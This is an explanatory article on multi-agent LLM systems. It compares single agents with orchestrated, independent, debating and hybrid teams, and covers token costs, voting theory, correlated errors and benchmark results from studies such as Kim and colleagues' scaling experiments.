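# Multi-Agent LLM Systems: Coordination Costs, Conflicting Outputs and Cross-Checking

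## What multi-agent systems are and what is claimed for them

A multi-agent large language model (LLM) system is software in which two or more agents, each running on an LLM, work on one task. An LLM reads text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and companies that sell access to models charge for both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. Contexts have a maximum length, and a model can use only facts that are in its context or that it learned in training.

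An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its context, reasons, acts through a tool such as a web search, reads the result and repeats, until it finishes or reaches a step limit. Each step takes one call to the model, which is a request to read the context and write the next piece of text.

Suppose a client asks an analyst for a report on a company's revenue, costs and market position. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) gives this split as an example of work that several agents can do at the same time. Suppose also that the company sold a division in the spring, and that a single regulatory filing records the sale. The sale matters to every part of the report because it lowered both revenue and costs.

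*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Kim and Liu's article, defines a single-agent system as one that does all its perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own drafts. A multi-agent system has at least two such loops, each with its own context. The agents pass messages, share a workspace, or just produce outputs that a later step combines.

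### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent and four kinds of team. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts teams whose agents interact into much the same kinds, and likens centralized teams to wolf packs, decentralized ones to flocks of birds and hybrid ones to bee colonies.

A single agent keeps what it has found in one context, so when it turns to costs it can still read the filing about the sale, unless the history has outgrown the limit and the software has cut part of it. The drawback is that it does one thing at a time. In one run that Kim and colleagues examined, a lone agent with a financial question searched the news, looked at filings in limited depth, and then spent its third to seventh turns going from source to source without enough breadth.

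Independent agents split the report and work at the same time. One covers revenue, one costs and one the market, and none of them reads what the others write. A last step merges the three texts. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, because they wanted to isolate the effect of parallel work. So if the revenue agent finds the filing and the cost agent does not, the finished report may attribute the fall in revenue to the sale and, a page later, praise the management for its savings.

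Kim and colleagues call an orchestrator with workers a centralized arrangement. The orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each worker reads only its own assignment and search results, while the orchestrator reads the workers' reports. The orchestrator can notice that two reports disagree about the spring and send the cost worker back for another round, but only if the revenue worker's report mentions the sale. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes workers that return "distilled findings". This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but it also means that the workers leave out some of what they found.

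In a decentralized system, agents discuss as peers, without an orchestrator. Each agent writes an answer, reads all the others, revises its own, and repeats this for a set number of rounds or until the agents agree. The news of the sale now reaches every agent in the first exchange, provided that the agent that found it included it in its answer. But the amount of reading grows quickly with the number of agents. Each of n agents reads n − 1 answers, so a round involves n(n − 1) readings, which is six for three agents and ninety for ten.

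In the hybrid design, the orchestrator keeps control, but workers can also send some messages directly to each other. The cost worker can ask the revenue worker about the spring without going through the orchestrator, which still assigns the parts and puts the report together. Anthropic notes that systems in use often mix designs. For example, an orchestrator may manage the whole job, while the part that needs the most collaboration uses a shared store that every agent can read and write.

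The number of model calls depends on n, the number of agents (not counting an orchestrator); k, the number of steps each agent may take before it hands over; r, the number of rounds an orchestrator runs; d, the number of discussion rounds; and p, the number of rounds of direct messages in a hybrid. The table gives the order of growth according to Kim and colleagues, with a worked example for n = k = r = d = 3 and p = 1.

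| Arrangement | Model calls grow as | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | k | 3 |
| Independent agents | nk + 1 | 10 |
| Orchestrator with workers | rnk + r | 30 |
| Peers in discussion | dnk + 1 | 28 |
| Hybrid | rnk + r + p | 31 |

These are rough upper limits, since agents may stop early. A lone agent would also normally get more than three steps. Kim and colleagues allowed it ten. Their teams had three agents, each with three steps per round, and ran for three rounds of discussion or up to five rounds under an orchestrator. The same arithmetic gives at most 10 calls for the single agent, 28 for the discussion and 50 for the orchestrated team. Even a small team can make many calls, because the number of agents is multiplied by the number of rounds.

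### Three claims and their origins

The case for these designs rests on three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that specialists do better work, so that an agent whose instructions, tools and context concern only costs will write a better section on costs than an agent that has to write everything. The idea became popular in 2023 with systems that imitated a software company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divided programming into design, coding and testing, and assigned each subtask to a pair of agents, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The agents had roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) used five roles, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer. Hong and colleagues distrusted free conversation, which they compared to the telephone game,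 where a message changes as people pass it on. Their agents instead published documents in fixed formats to a shared pool, and each agent took from it what its role required.

Both groups tested the value of roles by removing them. In MetaGPT, an engineer agent alone scored 1 out of 4 for whether its code ran, and a team of four scored 4, though on only two tasks. In ChatDev, an overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22 when the researchers deleted the role descriptions but kept the same number of agents. The programmer agent, for example, produced graphical interfaces when instructed to prefer them, and command-line programs when not. The ChatDev result is good evidence for detailed instructions but weaker evidence for teams than it looks, because a single agent can be given detailed instructions too.

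Another claim is that agents catch each other's errors. Hong and colleagues made it for their assembly line, but its best-known form is debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each then receives the others' answers and is asked to update its own, and the exchange repeats. In one of their examples, the agents had to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's working, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

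Du and colleagues reported that debate beat both a single answer and a simple vote on arithmetic and school mathematics, and that it sometimes reached the right answer when every agent had started with a wrong one. A vote cannot do that. They were also frank about the weaknesses. Debate costs more; in long debates the models tended to attend only to the latest messages; and the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and affirmed it with confidence. (The word has an older use in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that AI systems argue before a human judge. In Du and colleagues' procedure there is no judge.)

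The remaining claim, that rounds of reflection improve the result, does not require a team. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop with three parts. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a few sentences about what went wrong. Those sentences are stored in a memory, which usually holds one to three such notes, and the actor reads it before trying again. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts the result or the attempts run out. The method solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The best earlier result was 80%, from GPT-4.

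The loop depends heavily on how the evaluator judges each attempt. For the programming problems, the agent wrote and ran its own tests. For a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared each attempt with the correct answer and told the agent whether it was wrong, without showing it that answer. A company report has no correct answer to compare against. In the two-agent version of the loop, which Anthropic calls generator-verifier, one agent writes and another accepts the draft or returns it with criticism. Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond whether the output is good will "rubber-stamp" it.

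Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy rose with the number of agents, and the title of their paper, *More Agents Is All You Need*, has become a slogan accompanying these claims. In their basic method, an "agent" is one answer from a model. They put the same question to the model up to 40 times and took the answer with the most support. There were no specialised roles, and no answer was revised or based on another. Kim and Liu cite the paper as an example of the work behind the common assumption that "more agents are better". Kim and Liu's own measurements contradict that assumption as a general rule, showing large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

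### What a team costs

The resources a team of agents uses are easiest to count in tokens. Each agent uses tokens to read its instructions and background, and each message uses tokens when one agent writes it and again for each agent that reads it. Another measure is the number of turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. If one agent would finish the company report in 8 turns and a team takes 20, the overhead is 150%. The percentage doesn't directly measure the extra money spent, because turns differ in length.

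A multi-agent system can be faster or slower than a single agent. Three agents working in parallel may finish before one agent that does the three parts in order. But an orchestrator that waits for all its workers can't continue until the slowest one finishes, and Anthropic points out that if the workers run one after another, the user pays for several agents without gaining speed.

Lost context is harder to measure. The revenue worker may reduce the many pages of the filing about the sale to a one-page report, which the orchestrator then reduces to a single line for the cost worker. According to Anthropic's guide, critical details are often gone after several such handoffs. This can happen without any agent making a mistake, because the revenue worker had no information about what the cost worker would need. A single agent also loses material when its context fills up, so a comparison of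 the two designs has to count the losses in both.

Agents that do not know what the others have assumed can produce incompatible accounts of the same year or, when they share files, make incompatible changes to the same document. Someone then has to find and resolve the conflict, which takes more turns. Agents can also get stuck in a loop. Anthropic describes one in which an agent posts a finding, a second responds, and the first responds to the response, using tokens without making progress. Its remedy is an explicit stopping rule, such as a time budget or a limit on rounds without new findings.

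### What a team should have to beat

ChatDev illustrates how easily a comparison can overstate the benefit of using a team of agents. Qian and colleagues compared their agents with GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system that wrote its program in one step. The team's quality score was 0.40, and the single agent's was 0.14. But the team also used about 22,900 tokens compared with 7,200, took 148 seconds compared with 16, and could run its program and read the error messages before submitting it. Because the experiment cannot separate these factors, the gain may have come from the roles and the conversation, or equally from using three times as many tokens and having a chance to fix bugs.

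One quick answer is about the least a model can do. The same model could think for longer, check its figures with tools, or answer several times. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) calls the last option self-consistency. This method samples several separate lines of reasoning from one model, with some randomness so that they differ, and keeps only the most common final answer.

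Voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered. If no wrong answer comes up more than, say, 10% of the time, the right one wins the vote once there are enough samples. But if one mistake comes up 40% of the time, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Long outputs such as company reports are harder to vote on because no two samples are identical. For computer code, Li and colleagues chose the sample most similar to all the others. For a company report, one could vote on the individual figures.

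Their paper also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On school mathematics problems, the small model Llama2-13B got 35% right with a single answer and 59% with a vote over 40 answers. The model and the questions were the same, and the agents did not communicate. A team that makes 40 calls on such a problem therefore has to beat 59%. A score of 50% would be better than the single answer but worse than the vote. Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote among three agents, which is better practice than most early work, but the debate gave the same three agents a second round and so used at least twice as many calls.

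The remedy is a matched budget, a comparison in which both systems may use the same amount of a named resource. If three agents may use 10,000 thinking tokens each (tokens a model uses to reason before it answers), the single agent may use 30,000, with the same tools. The resource must be named because the choice can change the result. An equal token limit favours the single agent because it uses no tokens on messages, while an equal time limit favours the team because its agents can work in parallel. Counting only the tokens that agents write leaves out the tokens they read from one another, which may be most of the total in a discussion among many agents.

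Kim and colleagues say they equalised the maximum number of steps and total reasoning tokens between the single-agent and multi-agent systems, with tokens averaging 4,800 per attempt. But the step limits they list, ten for the single agent and up to 45 for the workers under an orchestrator, do not look equal, so the fairness of their comparison depends mainly on the token match.

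## What theory says communication and checking can add

Several mathematical arguments address whether a team of agents should outperform a single agent in a fair comparison, where both have the same budget. Each relies on a simplified model of how agents use the text they read, so its assumptions matter as much as its conclusions.

### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the most general argument in favour of a single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of a single agent, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that the agents of a team pass to one another. An agent has to write M from the material in C, by summarising it, selecting from it or commenting on it. M is therefore a function of C, perhaps with some randomness. A standard theorem, the data processing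 inequality, then gives

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the company report example, a worker's summary of the regulatory filing can only repeat the filing's information about the sale of the division or leave it out, in which case nobody can recover it from the summary.

Tran and Kiela also put the argument in terms of errors. Suppose a team reaches its answer by applying some rule to M. A single agent with C could write the same messages itself, apply the same rule and be right exactly as often. It might also do better with a rule that uses information the messages omit. So the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

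The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it shows only what a single agent could achieve. The inequality compares the best possible readers of C and of M, and language models are not optimal readers. The proof also sets no limit on tokens, although Tran and Kiela apply it to systems with equal budgets. A single agent may need a lot of reasoning to imitate a whole team in its own context. It must also have all the material that the team has. If three workers search different databases and a single agent runs out of steps after the first one, the workers' messages are no longer a function of the single agent's context, and the theorem does not apply.

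Tran and Kiela also account for imperfect reading. Models often overlook facts in long contexts, particularly in the middle, and irrelevant text distracts them. They define a model's effective context as the part of C it actually uses, and treat it as a degraded copy of C, with some passages missing or buried in noise. More degradation can only lose information. Under the theorem, the full context still ranks above the messages, but the effective context need not. Suppose the filing runs to 300 pages, and a lone agent with the filing and much else in its context misses the paragraph about the sale. A worker that reads only the filing may find that paragraph and report the sale in one line, which gives the fact the lone agent missed even though it contains far less information than the filing.

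The theory therefore predicts that a single agent should outperform a team when the context is short and clean, that its lead should shrink as the context gets worse, and that a well-designed team may sometimes overtake it. In Tran and Kiela's own experiments, on questions that require combining several facts, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every thinking-token budget except the smallest.

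*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on how to compare multi-agent systems fairly, distinguishes the evidence that every agent receives from the private evidence that only one agent receives. If the agents' combined private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond the shared evidence, no conversation among them can add anything either, regardless of its rules or length. This applies, for example, to five copies of a model given the same exam question.

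Conversation between the agents can still help, because the result concerns information in the technical sense, and a model can have all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong. An agent that points to an overlooked line in a document everyone has adds no new information, but it can prevent a mistake. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this as a gain from extra computation. A single agent can use extra computation too, so it takes an experiment, rather than the theorem, to determine whether debate or a vote makes better use of the same number of tokens.

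When the evidence is split among agents, communication can add information even if no single agent's evidence helps another on its own. *PACE* gives an example with three agents. Each holds one private bit, set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows only its own bit can only guess. Learning a second bit doesn't help, because the third can still change the answer, but all three bits together determine it. A researcher who checked only whether any one agent's evidence helped another would wrongly conclude that the agents had no useful information to share.

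Voting fails here because a majority of three coin flips is itself a coin flip. But a single agent that held all three bits could answer without any messages. Splitting the evidence gives communication an advantage over voting, but it gives a team an advantage over a single agent only if something prevents the single agent from having or using all the evidence.

### Voting and shared errors

The theory of voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority of an odd number of voters is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as voters are added. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter.

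If five voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three being right is 30.9%, of exactly four 36.0% and of all five 16.8%, which adds up to 83.7%. The gain of nearly 14 points over a single voter comes entirely from errors falling on different voters, since no voter has learned anything or changed its answer.

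For questions with more than two possible answers, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a guarantee for voting that requires more voters as the margin between the right answer and the most popular wrong one shrinks. If a model choosing among four options picks the right one 40% of the time and the most popular wrong one 30% of the time, the guarantee applies only above 400 voters. The bound is cautious, and voting usually helps with far fewer voters, but five agents is still a small number when the model is nearly undecided.

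Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the five voters answer independently half the time and all give the same answer the other half, perhaps because they read the same misleading passage. Each voter is still right 70% of the time. The majority is right 83.7% of the time when the voters answer independently and 70% when they share an answer, for an average of 76.8%. This sharing halves the gain from voting, regardless of the number of voters.

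| Voters, each right 70% of the time | Majority right, all independent | Majority right, one shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 23 | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 85.0% |

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a smaller number of independent voters. If any two of K answers have correlation ρ, the average of all K has about the same variance as the average of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers. In the example with shared draws, ρ is 0.5, so five voters are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of voters is equivalent to more than two. The formula is only a rough guide because it describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a vote.

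Copies of one model have correlated errors even if they never communicate. If a model with 70% average accuracy has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote among five copies reaches 83.7%. If it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. Real models are somewhere in between. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 separate answers from a small Llama model to each of 250 difficult multiple-choice questions and measured an average correlation of 0.49. By the formula, the 16 answers were worth about two independent answers.

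### Whether debate improves the average agent

In a debate, the agents read each other's answers before the final vote. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how the agents respond to what they read, and existing theoretical models make quite different assumptions about that.

In the model of Choi and colleagues, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer. Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each has a 70% chance of being right. If four of them answer correctly, everyone's weights become 11 and 4, and the chance of a right answer in the next round rises to 73%. If only two do, the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance falls to 60%. On average, 3.5 of the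 five answers are right, which gives an expected weight of 10.5 out of 15, so the expected chance of a right answer stays at 70%.

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Under that condition, some debates correct an error and others spread one, but the two effects cancel over many questions.

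The condition holds if the agents start out identical and each reads all the others. It can fail if each agent reads only some of the others. In a ring of four, for example, an agent may not see a correct answer given on the opposite side. After the first round, its two neighbours believe in that answer more strongly than it does, and they tend to raise its belief. The condition can also fail if the agents differ in ability. For such groups, Choi and colleagues derive the result only for the group's pooled belief, provided that every agent reads all the others and all hold their beliefs equally firmly. They also leave open what happens when agents speak in turn or when a summariser sits between rounds.

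The most questionable assumption is that agents only count answers. A message adds one to a weight whether it contains a proof or a bare guess. In the treasure chest example, one agent corrected its total after reading another's working. Proponents of debate hope that sound arguments will persuade more than unsound ones in this way, but the model assumes they don't. It shows that debate has no benefit *unless* right answers persuade more than wrong ones, which is useful but narrower than the authors' statement that voting does "essentially all the work". In their measurements, average agent accuracy stayed mostly flat over five rounds, as the theory predicts, but one language model's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic questions. Accuracy should not drift that far if agents only count answers, so something else was probably affecting it too.

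Other theorists change the assumption and get a different answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) keeps the same weights but lets each agent state its confidence, so that the agents reading its answer can weigh it accordingly. If confidence correlates even loosely with being right, belief in the right answer drifts upwards. The paper's other proposal, to start with more varied answers, leaves the drift at zero but raises the initial chance of success. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale with a model by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a majority vote. In that model, agents answer according to a hidden concept that they infer from the question and the discussion. The two results are compatible, because the martingale result rules out an average gain only when the agents are alike and every answer counts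 the same.

Debate can make a group's answer less accurate even when it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses pure imitation, where in each round every agent either keeps its answer or, with some fixed probability, copies a randomly chosen other agent. The average accuracy stays the same, but the answers grow more alike until the agents all agree, and the group is then right only as often as a single agent was at the start. For example, five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time would be right 83.7% of the time if they voted before debating, but only 70% of the time once they all agree. If the probability of copying is one half, two rounds reduce five independent answers to the equivalent of about 2.2.

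A different model in *PACE* ignores beliefs and only tracks which agents are right. In each round, a wrong agent turns right with probability a, and a right agent turns wrong with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents is right, p changes in one round by (1 − p)a − pb. The change is zero at

p* = a/(a + b).

Accuracy falls if it starts above this threshold and rises if it starts below. Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so that a wrong agent is twice as likely to turn right as a right agent is to turn wrong, and p* is two thirds. If 80 of 100 agents are right at the start, four of the 20 wrong ones turn right and eight of the 80 right ones turn wrong, leaving 76 right. If only 50 are right at the start, ten turn right and five turn wrong, leaving 55 right. The distance to the threshold shrinks by 30% in every round, so after three rounds about 71 agents are right in the stronger group and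 about 61 in the weaker one. A strong group can lose accuracy even though its agents correct errors more readily than they introduce them, because many more of its agents have a right answer to lose than a wrong one to fix.

The threshold depends on a and b staying constant no matter how many peers are right. *PACE* also considers agents that respond to the size of the opposition. If their chance of switching is proportional to the share of peers on the other side, and right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, the expected share of right answers doesn't change, so the process is again a martingale. If a larger opposing side has a more than proportional effect, majorities grow, whether they are right or wrong. So a group that starts at 80% right should decline if a and b are constant, stay level if the effect is proportional, and improve if it is more than proportional. The mathematics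 alone can't establish which of these models describes language models.

Counting how often agents change their answers doesn't show whether they influenced each other. An agent that ignored its peers and drew a fresh answer every round would also switch back and forth. If each draw had a 70% chance of being right, the agent would show a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, which gives a threshold of exactly 70%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to compare the switches in a debate with those in a control run without communication.

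The instructions that agents receive may matter too. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) treat debate as a game between two agents with a judge, who benefits only if the messages contain new information about the answer. When each debater is rewarded for winning, the game always has an equilibrium in which the messages are unrelated to the truth, so competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge benefits. When the debaters are rewarded for agreeing, they drop disagreements that might have changed the verdict. Chen and colleagues propose rewarding them for adding information instead, and prove that this is at least as good as the other two rewards.

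The proof is less impressive than it sounds because it assumes the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the alternatives. It also assumes that the cooperative debaters try to be informative, which a designer can only ask for in a prompt. The diagnosis of the two failures is more convincing and does not depend on the ranking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found settings in which competitive debate does inform the judge.

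### What the messages cost

A team also has to earn back what it spends on messages. The fair comparison is with the number of independent answers that the same tokens would buy, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for it. Let r be the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt that it reads. With a prompt of 400 tokens and an answer of 100, r is 0.2. A debate among K agents over T rounds, in which each agent reads the other agents' previous answers from the second round on, costs as much as

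KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. The term KT counts the calls, each of which has a prompt and an answer like any other sample. The rest counts the K(K − 1) readings in each of the T − 1 later rounds, and each reading costs a fraction r of a sample.

For five agents and three rounds, this comes to 15 + 40r. The debate uses as many tokens as 23 samples when r = 0.2, and as many as 47 when r = 0.8, where the answers are long compared with the question. In an experiment with five agents and three rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured 19,571 tokens per question for the debate and 874 for one sample, a ratio of about 22. At r = 0.2, doubling the team to ten agents raises token use from 23 samples to 66. Passing along the whole history instead of only the last round raises it for five agents to 15 + 75r, or 30 samples at r = 0.2. The formula assumes that agents share everything they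 write, and it counts tokens read and tokens written equally, so the cost in money may differ.

If all answers were independent and right 70% of the time, a vote over 23 samples would be right 97.9% of the time. The debate has only five final answers to vote on, so to match that accuracy, its agents would have to become much more accurate over the rounds without their answers becoming much more correlated. A vote over correlated samples is easier to match, because extra samples help less. In the example with shared draws, a vote over 23 samples is right only 83.9% of the time. But a debate's answers will usually be correlated as well, and they tend to become more so with each round.

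A fixed token limit also constrains the team. Suppose a system may use 30,000 tokens in total, every call starts with 400 tokens of instructions, and each message is 100 tokens long. A single agent making one call has 29,600 tokens left for thinking. Five agents that debate for three rounds, reading the full history each time, make 15 calls and have about 1,100 tokens left for each call. The difference hardly matters on a question that needs 500 tokens of thought, but it matters a great deal on one that needs a long, unbroken chain of reasoning.

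### Three conditions under which communication can help

*PACE* identifies split evidence, an outside check and less correlated errors as three conditions under which communication could still raise accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not claim that the list is complete, or that published studies have established any of the three effects. Each effect needs its own control experiment, and as far as the author knows, none of the comparisons that *PACE* pools from nine studies includes one.

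**Split evidence.** Agents can inform each other only if they know different things that bear on the answer, as in the example of the three bits. They must also mention what they know, and the agents reading their messages must understand and combine it. If the answer depends on ten private facts, and each has an independent 90% chance of appearing in a message, all ten appear only 35% of the time. Models that do most of their reasoning in private may pass on even less. To show that communication helped, a researcher should compare the team with a vote among agents that have the same partial views, and with a single agent that has all the evidence.

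**An outside check.** A check such as a program's test suite can let good changes through and stop bad ones, which lowers b much more than a. Suppose again that a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and that the check accepts 90% of changes to a right answer and 10% of changes to a wrong one. Then a falls to 0.18 and b to 0.01, and the threshold rises from 67% to about 95%, so a group that starts at 80% now improves.

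At that level of accuracy, the group gains as long as the check lets through fewer than 45% of the bad changes. At 95% accuracy the limit drops to about 9%, so better agents need a better check. A reviewer built on the same model, with the same blind spots, may let too many bad changes through. Tests that an agent writes for itself, as in the reflection loop of Shinn and colleagues, may have the same weakness. A single agent can also use a test suite, so the control is to draw independent samples from one agent, filter them with the same check and see whether the team still does better.

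Agents built on different models may fail on different questions, which would make their errors less correlated. If the correlation between five answers falls from 0.5 to 0.25, they are worth 2.5 independent answers instead of 1.7. Chen and colleagues measured the most that could be gained by having two models look for mistakes in another model's output. A perfect judge, which sided with the right model whenever at least one of the two was right, would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task, but a real judge has to work out which model is right.

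Lower correlation also does not guarantee a better vote, because a weaker model can add as many errors as it cancels. In an exploratory test in *PACE*, a mix of two small models had clearly less correlated errors than copies of a single model, yet its majority vote was only 0.3 points more accurate, well within the noise. A vote can use the diversity of several models without any messages between them, so a debate among different models shows a benefit from discussion only if it beats a plain vote among those same models.

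## Controlled comparisons of divided and undivided work

Experiments that hold the budget fixed are needed to show whether a real team gains enough from its messages to justify the budget they use, because a proof about ideal readers cannot settle this. Kim and colleagues ran one of the broadest such experiments. Their December 2025 preprint covered 180 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covered 260 and withdrew some of the preprint's stronger claims.

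Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, worked alone and in four kinds of team on four benchmarks. Eight models did the same on two more benchmarks. The prompts, tools and total token budget stayed the same, and only the arrangement and the model changed.

### Results on six benchmarks

Finance Agent has 50 questions of the kind an entry-level analyst gets. BrowseComp-Plus has 100 searches for facts scattered across many web pages, WorkBench has 100 office tasks such as sending email and rescheduling appointments, and PlanCraft has 100 crafting problems from the game Minecraft. SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) contributed only 20 tasks each. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. The last two rows are averages over the nine models for which Kim and colleagues list results.

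| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator with workers | Peers in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| WorkBench | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| PlanCraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

Relative changes range from +80.8% for an orchestrated team on financial questions to −70.0% for independent agents on PlanCraft. The mean is close to zero, at −0.3% (−3.5% in the preprint), because large gains and losses cancel out.

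Kim and colleagues print records of two runs to explain the contrast. In the PlanCraft run, a lone agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because the lookup is instant and every agent could see the inventory. In the financial run, the lone agent went from source to source without enough breadth. The orchestrator assigned one worker to the news and regulation, one to the company's filings and one to the effects on operations, and then merged their findings.

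Their explanation is that agents can study the parts of a financial report separately, whereas every crafting move changes the inventory on which the next move depends. This is plausible, but the complexity score they give each benchmark, from 0 to 1, adds little support. The score partly reflects how much teams lost on that benchmark, so it can't also explain the loss. It also barely differs between the two extreme cases, at 0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft.

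The independent agents' result is the most informative for the financial questions. They scored about 55% without exchanging messages, compared with 35% for the single agent, and an orchestrator added another eight points. So about 20 points of the 28-point gain came from three agents working in parallel, without checking or coordination. Part of this may be an effect of the scoring, since a longer, joined answer is more likely to contain the items in the graders' rubric.

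Part of it may also come from the single agent's ten-step limit. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns across the experiment, while the orchestrated team averaged 27.7. A human expert needs 15 to 30 minutes and several documents to answer a financial question in this set. The experiment did not include a single agent with 28 turns and the same token budget, which might have read more of those documents and closed some of the gap. The result is therefore good evidence that more searching helps with broad questions, but weaker evidence that several agents have to do it.

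### What the measures count

Overhead, measured as extra turns relative to a single agent, was 58% for independent agents, 263% for peers in discussion, 285% for an orchestrator with workers and 515% for the hybrid. The preprint at one point described these figures as multiples of the token budget, which cannot be right if every system used the same number of tokens. The extra turns imply less reasoning per turn. With 4,800 tokens per attempt, a single agent has about 670 tokens for each of its 7.2 turns, and the hybrid team has about 110 for each of its 44.3.

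From these averages, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for how the number of turns grows with team size. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and they conclude that reasoning gets too thin beyond three or four agents. Their own trial of two Gemini models with up to nine agents doesn't fit that limit very well. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro under an orchestrator showed diminishing returns only beyond five.

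Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator holds the amplification to 4.4 times. The final version of the study distinguishes the 17.2 figure, which is estimated from the text of the traces, from the ratio of task error rates, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents could not have failed 17 times as many tasks, because single agents failed on 53% of the tasks in the first four benchmarks and even a doubling would exceed 100%. Independent agents failed on 63%, which is 1.18 times as many.

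In another passage, on factual errors, teams with some form of review made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on the financial questions, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The two sets of figures almost certainly measure different things, since an orchestrated team could hardly amplify errors fourfold and also reduce them by a fifth. The 17.2 figure is therefore best left out of any argument about how often teams are wrong.

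The breakdown by type of error is more useful for the claim that agents catch each other's mistakes.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | – |
| Omits established context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | – |
| Numbers drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
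| Agents miscoordinate | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

Independent agents and an orchestrated team make the cleanest comparison here, because both use three agents to search and differ mainly in whether an orchestrator reads and compares the results. Omitted context falls from 24.1% with independent agents to 8.3% with the orchestrated team. Handoffs lose material, as the information theory predicts, but in this experiment the orchestrator apparently recovered more than it lost. The hybrid, which adds direct messages between workers, has nearly seven times the orchestrated team's rate of miscoordination.

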